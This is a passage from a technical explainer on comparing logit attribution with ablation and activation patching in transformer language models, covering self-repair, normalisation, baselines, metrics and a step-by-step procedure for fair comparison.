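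The model's weights give some indication of which components will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. The closeness of the match correlated with the size of the slope (rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model) but did not predict its sign. For the GPT-2 heads, a correlation of 0.82 appeared only in the weights that compute queries and keys, when the name movers' output entered through the query. This suggests that the name movers change where later heads attend, though ten heads are too few to be sure. A projection of the name movers onto the vocabulary would not show this connection.

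### Two different figures for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response they examined, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different quantities under different interventions.

| Study | Intervention | What the percentage describes | Share due to normalisation |
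|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head replaced, on ordinary text | The head's direct effect on the correct logit, with each token's share capped | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons moved towards their value on a partner prompt | The change in a single later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Ten heads of GPT-2 XL zeroed | The total repair of the logit difference | About 14% |
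| Gong and colleagues | Three heads of GPT-2 small zeroed | The growth in the backup heads' ablation effects | About 20% |

Rushing and Nanda's figure includes the amplification of the whole logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15. The same ratio changes a neuron's contribution of −2.86 by only −0.06, and this lowers the logit further instead of repairing it. Normalisation can therefore have a large effect on the final logit while explaining almost none of the change in a single neuron that lowers it.

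The interventions also affect the scale differently. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with a different one, which need not shorten it. On true statements in the Qwen model, the stream got longer at larger doses. The 4.5% comes from the most extreme dose, far outside the normal range, and the largest share at full reversal was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't carry over to deletion, so it doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's finding.

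### Competing explanations

There is little direct evidence that models have spare heads in case others fail. A language model never loses a head in normal use, so a spare would seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss, but they didn't test this. The backup name movers also have uses besides backup, since Rushing and Nanda found that they sometimes move names in ordinary text when no head has been removed.

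Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour an explanation they call iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. If an early head copies the right name, less error remains, so later heads that could have copied it contribute less. If the early head is missing, the error remains and a later head corrects it. Similarly, a component that normally reduces an overconfident prediction would do less when the prediction is weaker. Backup and reduced opposition would then both result from ordinary processing.

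Some experiments fit this account. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. They also added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input. The head's direct effect shrank, as it should if the head responds to signs that its output is already present. Other heads became stronger in the same test, so the behaviour isn't universal.

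The account also fits some heads poorly. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. A head that supplies an intermediate result, such as the S-inhibition heads, may have no later substitute that can act in time. The Pythia results are also hard to reconcile with the account, since the 12-billion-parameter model has more layers in which to correct an error than the 410-million-parameter model but corrects less of it. Larger models may reach the answer later, which would leave fewer layers for the correction.

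Much of self-repair may also be an artefact of ablation, which can create a combination of activations that no text would produce and that the model was never trained to handle. The normalisation effect, for example, follows from dividing by a smaller scale and needs no learned response. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases have similarly mundane causes.

Artefacts of extreme values can't be the whole explanation, because milder interventions cause repair too. Gupta and colleagues kept ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M active but rounded their weights to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, later components responded even when the core neuron stayed between two values it takes on real prompts. The rest of the model's activations came from one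 of those prompts, so the altered value could still be unnatural in combination with them. Even these experiments therefore don't show exactly how the same components would behave on unmodified text.

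## What goes wrong when the two kinds of result are compared?

When a head's attribution and its ablation effect disagree, self-repair or erasure may be the cause. The disagreement may also come from differences in the baselines, prompts or metrics used for the two measurements. These differences can also make the two results agree when they shouldn't.

### Three uses of the word "direct"

To measure a direct effect, McGrath and colleagues freeze every other component, while Wang and colleagues freeze only the other attention heads. Removing the head in the earlier example therefore had a direct effect of −1.0 by the first definition but −0.4 by the second, which includes the response of a later MLP.

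Wang and colleagues also use the term "direct effect" for one head's effect on another. For example, they measure a head's effect on the S-inhibition heads' keys by letting a change reach the output only through those keys. A head can score highly on this measure without contributing directly to the logits.

A third usage appears in *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that keeps full attention only for the heads that matter most for retrieval. The paper says that activation patching measures a component's direct effect, with all other components remaining at their clean values. Read literally, this describes McGrath and colleagues' definition. But in ordinary activation patching, later components respond to the change, so the result is a total effect, which in the example would be −0.1 instead of −1.0.

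Researchers can avoid this problem by stating which components stayed frozen and whether the normalisation did too. One figure can then be converted into another by adding or subtracting the responses of the components that were frozen in only one of the two measurements.

### Compared with what?

Direct logit attribution compares a head's output with zero, while mean ablation compares it with the head's average output. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference on one prompt and 0.8 on an average prompt. Mean ablation then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, even if no later component responds. A reader who compares this with the attribution of 1.0 might wrongly conclude that later components had compensated for 80% of the loss.

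The correction is to subtract the replacement's own attribution, as the earlier formula for the direct effect does. How much this matters depends on the metric. In Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, a name mover's average output raises the logits of names in general without favouring "Mary" over "John". Subtracting it should therefore barely change the head's contribution to the logit difference, but it may greatly change the head's contribution to the logit of "Mary" alone.

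### How the contrasting prompt changes the answer

Activation patching uses another prompt as the baseline, and the choice of prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The table gives fuller results from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-2 small continued prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-". They replaced heads' outputs with those from a run with a scrambled number or from a prompt with a different number. The intact model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. The KL divergence measures how far the predictions after each replacement are from the intact model's.

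| Heads replaced | Number predicted, after noise | Number predicted, after a different number | KL divergence, after noise | KL divergence, after a different number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% | 2.328 | 3.108 |

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seem to help the model predict a number when tested with noise, but seem to do almost nothing when tested with a different number. The bottom row shows why these results are compatible. Noise reaching every head mostly stops the model from predicting numbers, while a different number reaching every head changes which numbers it predicts but not how often it predicts one.

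Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that head 6.1, like head 5.6, helps to detect a number, and the evidence for head 6.1 is clearer. Patching head 5.6 with a different number changed the distribution over number completions slightly more than noise did (0.008 against 0.006), so this head may also carry a little information about which number it was.

An attribution has to measure the same contrast as the experiment it is compared with. For the noise experiment, a researcher should project the head's output onto number tokens as a group, relative to other tokens. For the other experiment, the researcher should project it onto the numbers that fit one prompt, relative to the numbers that fit the other prompt.

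Noise causes another problem because it produces inputs that the model never saw in training. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the indirect object task. In normal runs, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping in the other name kept this attention pattern with the two names' roles reversed, while noise left the weights on the names at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful to the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

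The result of patching also depends on which words the researcher changes. Patching missed most of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. The name movers copy a name from the start of the sentence, so changing the names there directly changes what they copy.

Sometimes a contrasting prompt removes what is being studied. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for heads that resolve a conflict between examples in a prompt. If an earlier head encodes the conflict, replacing its output with output from a clean prompt removes the conflict. Patching would therefore identify that head as important even though it doesn't resolve anything. The paper instead uses attribution, which measures each head's contribution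 while the conflict is present. Both results can be correct, since the earlier head may well have a large total effect.

### Redundant and jointly needed heads

Ablation and patching can rank heads differently even with well-chosen prompts, as in the earlier "Nobel Peace" circuit. To include attribution in the comparison, suppose heads A and B each send a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and affect the logit only through a later neuron. That neuron adds the smaller signal to the logit if both are necessary (an AND gate), or the larger if either is enough (an OR gate).

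| Measurement for head A | Both needed (AND) | Either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | −1 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 | +1 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0 |

Removing head A doesn't reveal its role when the neuron acts as an OR gate, and restoring A doesn't reveal it when the neuron acts as an AND gate. Attribution misses A in both cases because only the neuron writes directly to the output. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a backup head is a natural example of an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier head is a natural example of an AND gate.

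Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found that restoring and removing heads gave conflicting results in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The regression version of TabPFN-2.5 has 18 layers, and they studied three heads in each. On a task where the target was $ab + c$, restoring clean outputs gave similar peak effects for heads 13.0, 6.2 and 12.1, at 0.228, 0.228 and 0.196 standard deviations. Ablating head 0.2 had an effect of 0.076, about five times the effect of ablating any other head, including 13.0 and 12.1.

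The researchers treat heads with the same number in different layers as one head, so they describe "Head 2" as most necessary in the first layer and most restorable in the seventh. But these are two separate heads, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. One possible explanation for the result is that the model depends on something the first-layer head (0.2) writes on every input, which patching between a normal and a shifted input would not reveal. The researchers don't specify what replaced the ablated outputs, so this explanation is hard to judge. TabPFN has no vocabulary to project onto, so the result concerns only the two interventions.

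### Metrics that turn the same change into different numbers

Attribution gives a change in logits, but many ablation studies report probability, loss or accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference was initially 4.6, the probability of the right answer falls from 99% to 97%, and the loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) rises by 0.017. If the difference was initially 0, the probability falls from 50% to 27% and the loss rises by 0.62. The loss rises 36 times as much in the second case, although the change in logit difference is the same.

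Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that oppose the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, so these heads had to lower the probability by at least 0.027. The right name's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, which meant a head had to remove nearly all of it. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected, although its effect was clear in the logit difference. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and head 10.7 went undetected as well.

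When we measure only the right answer's logit, adding 1 to every logit counts as a contribution to that answer, even though it doesn't change the prediction. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. The logit difference also avoids it, because the added 1 cancels.

Whether two methods appear to agree also depends on the statistic used to compare them. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared patching with its gradient-based approximation, attribution patching, across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The effects had a correlation of 0.983, but their ranks had a correlation of only 0.60. The two methods still shared 95% of their top 20 heads. A few large effects probably dominate the correlation between effects, while the rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of many heads with effects near zero. A low rank correlation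 therefore doesn't show that two methods disagree about which heads have the largest effects.

### Averages that hide disagreement

Averaging over prompts can hide disagreement between the two methods. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to the right answer's lead on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, and later heads always cancel its output completely. Its attribution is 1 or -1 on every prompt and its ablation effect is 0, but both average to zero.

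Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging. They note that Wang and colleagues' main test of their circuit can hide changes that cancel in this way, because it compares the circuit's average logit difference with the whole model's. Cancellation can also be useful. If a dataset includes questions about both which of two animals is bigger and which is smaller, the contributions of components that only promote common animal names cancel out. A researcher who relies on this should still look at the individual prompts.

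Averages cause particular trouble when they are used as denominators. On a second task, where the target was the square of the sum of 50 inputs, the TabPFN study first corrupted 25 inputs with random values. The effects on different examples mostly cancelled, which left an average gap of about −0.05 between the clean and corrupted predictions. Some heads appeared to restore a large percentage of this gap, but the results changed with the random seed. The study then shifted ten inputs by 3 instead, which produced a gap of −1.81.

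### When single effects don't add up to the group's

When the scale is fixed, attributions can be summed exactly over a group of heads, but the total may not equal the effect of intervening on the whole group, because the effects of interventions need not add up. Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They measured these effects in probability, which isn't additive, but other metrics also usually showed an excess of at least 20%.

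*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, from October 2026, treats the gap between summed attributions and the measured effect as a separate quantity. The study gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, and measured the logit difference between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect, $\Delta$, is the change in that difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

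Let $\Delta s_i$ be the change in head $i$'s attribution between the two counts, and let $N(H)$ be how much of the count effect disappears when the researchers zero a set of heads $H$. Then

$$\Big|\,N(H) - \sum_{i\in H}\Delta s_i\,\Big| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a bound on everything the attributions leave out. The paper stresses that $\varepsilon$ being small is an extra assumption and doesn't follow from the residual stream being a sum.

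The error can be as large as $\varepsilon/|\Delta|$ as a share of the count effect, so even a small $\varepsilon$ can matter if the count effect is small. With all the Bs first, $\Delta$ was 0.239, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would allow an error of 42%. With the symbols in random order, $\Delta$ was about 3.18, and the same $\varepsilon$ would allow an error of 3%.

The study therefore uses attribution only to shortlist 192 of the model's 384 heads. It tests these one at a time, keeps 48, and builds up a set of at most 12 by intervening on all the chosen heads together. Each set is scored separately on how much of the count effect disappears when its heads are zeroed and on how closely patching in their average outputs from the other count reproduces the effect. Zeroing a single head removed 91% of the count effect when the Bs came first, but zeroing 12 heads removed only 66% when the Cs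 came first. Zeroing random sets from the same layers removed 2% to 7%.

Heads chosen only on symbols also affected a task in ordinary language, where the model had to judge which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Zeroing eight of these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets. But sets chosen for one ordering of the symbols didn't always transfer to another, and patching them sometimes matched the count effect worse than no patching. Three of the four orderings also used only one fixed pair of prompts, so those results don't show how much the effects vary between prompts.

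### What did the ablation remove?

A comparison is meaningless if the ablation code removes the wrong thing. In an October 2026 audit, Huang found faulty code that removed a small part of every head in a layer instead of one whole head. Its results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation, both in GPT-2 small and in DistilGPT2, a smaller model.

Attribution provides a simple check on a zero ablation in GPT-2. If the ablation is correct, the head contributes nothing to the logits, and the contributions of the other heads in its layer, measured before the final scaling, are unchanged. After the faulty version, most of the head's output would remain.

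Huang's experiment also shows how accuracy can make heads look specific to one task when they aren't. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0.0% of the arithmetic problems. Removing the top copying heads could not have lowered its accuracy on arithmetic, so a researcher who measured only accuracy might have concluded that the heads were specific to copying. The log-probability of the right answer could still fall, which let Huang detect the damage to arithmetic.

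The choice of control heads also matters. Removing random heads from the same layers as Huang's top five lowered the log-probability by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads from the whole model and 0.412 for the top five. Four of the top five heads are in early layers (0.0, 0.7, 0.10 and 1.3), and the fifth is 11.0. The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 are not among them. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform the copying, and removing early heads may disrupt much of the later computation. Matched controls are also useful when heads are chosen by attribution, because of the circularity that Gema and colleagues tried to rule out.

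### Patching only one direction

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction of a component's output instead of all of it, hoping to isolate one piece of information. This can produce a large effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an input $x$ is either 1 or −1, and a model computes three numbers from it:

$$h = (x,\; x,\; 0), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + 2h_3 .$$

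The first number produces the right output. The second varies with $x$, but nothing uses it. The third could strongly affect the output but is always zero. We treat the second and third numbers as one component. If we patch the whole component from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = 1$, we get $(1, -1, 0)$, and the output stays at 1. So far, the component correctly appears irrelevant.

Suppose we now patch only the direction $(0, 1, 1)$, an equal mix of the second and third numbers. The part of $h$ along this direction is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ in the original run and $(0, -0.5, -0.5)$ in the other run. Replacing the first with the second gives $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output changes to −1. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the unused number into a change in the dormant one.

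A projection of the weights could seem to confirm this false result, because the third number has the largest output weight. Attribution on a normal run would correctly give that number a contribution of zero.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. In an MLP layer that plays little part in the known circuit, patching one direction between prompts with opposite name orders lowered the logit difference by about 1.3. Patching the whole layer between the same prompts raised it by about 0.4.

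Training a direction to have a large effect makes this more likely. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned directions with patching the whole state. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. The learned interventions also had effects outside the intended route, largely by changing attention at the position where the model gives its answer. A position with a small attention weight $\alpha$ gets a large weight only if its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A learned direction can raise the score that much, but whole-state patching doesn't. Many of these cases would show up if researchers also patched the whole component and checked that the direction varies on normal prompts as the explanation requires.

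### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Use the same prompts for both methods, and keep the prompts used to choose heads separate from those used to test them. Intervene only at the last token position, because attribution covers only what the head writes there. Zhang and Nanda, for example, patch each head at every position, which also includes its effects through earlier tokens.
2. Choose one replacement for the head's output and subtract its attribution from the head's own. If the replacement comes from another prompt, write down which information differs between the two.
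3. Measure both results as a change in the same logit difference, and record the two logits separately in case an intervention merely damages the wrong answer.
4. Measure the change with later components frozen and with them recomputed, each time with the final normalisation both frozen and free.
5. Compare the results prompt by prompt and against random heads from the same layers. If the claim is about a group of heads, intervene on the whole group at once.

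The fourth step gives four numbers. In the earlier example, the original logit difference is 3.4. Suppose that removing the head also shrinks the final scale enough to multiply every remaining contribution by 1.05, whether or not later components respond:

| | Normalisation frozen | Normalisation free |
|---|---|---|
| Later components frozen | −1.00 | −0.88 |
| Later components recomputed | −0.10 | +0.07 |

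The top left number should equal the baseline-corrected attribution exactly, and if it doesn't, the code has a mistake. Moving down a column shows how later components respond, and moving across a row shows the effect of normalisation. Here, an experiment that let both the later components and the normalisation change would suggest that removing the head slightly helps the model, even though the head's attribution is +1.0 and neither measurement is wrong.
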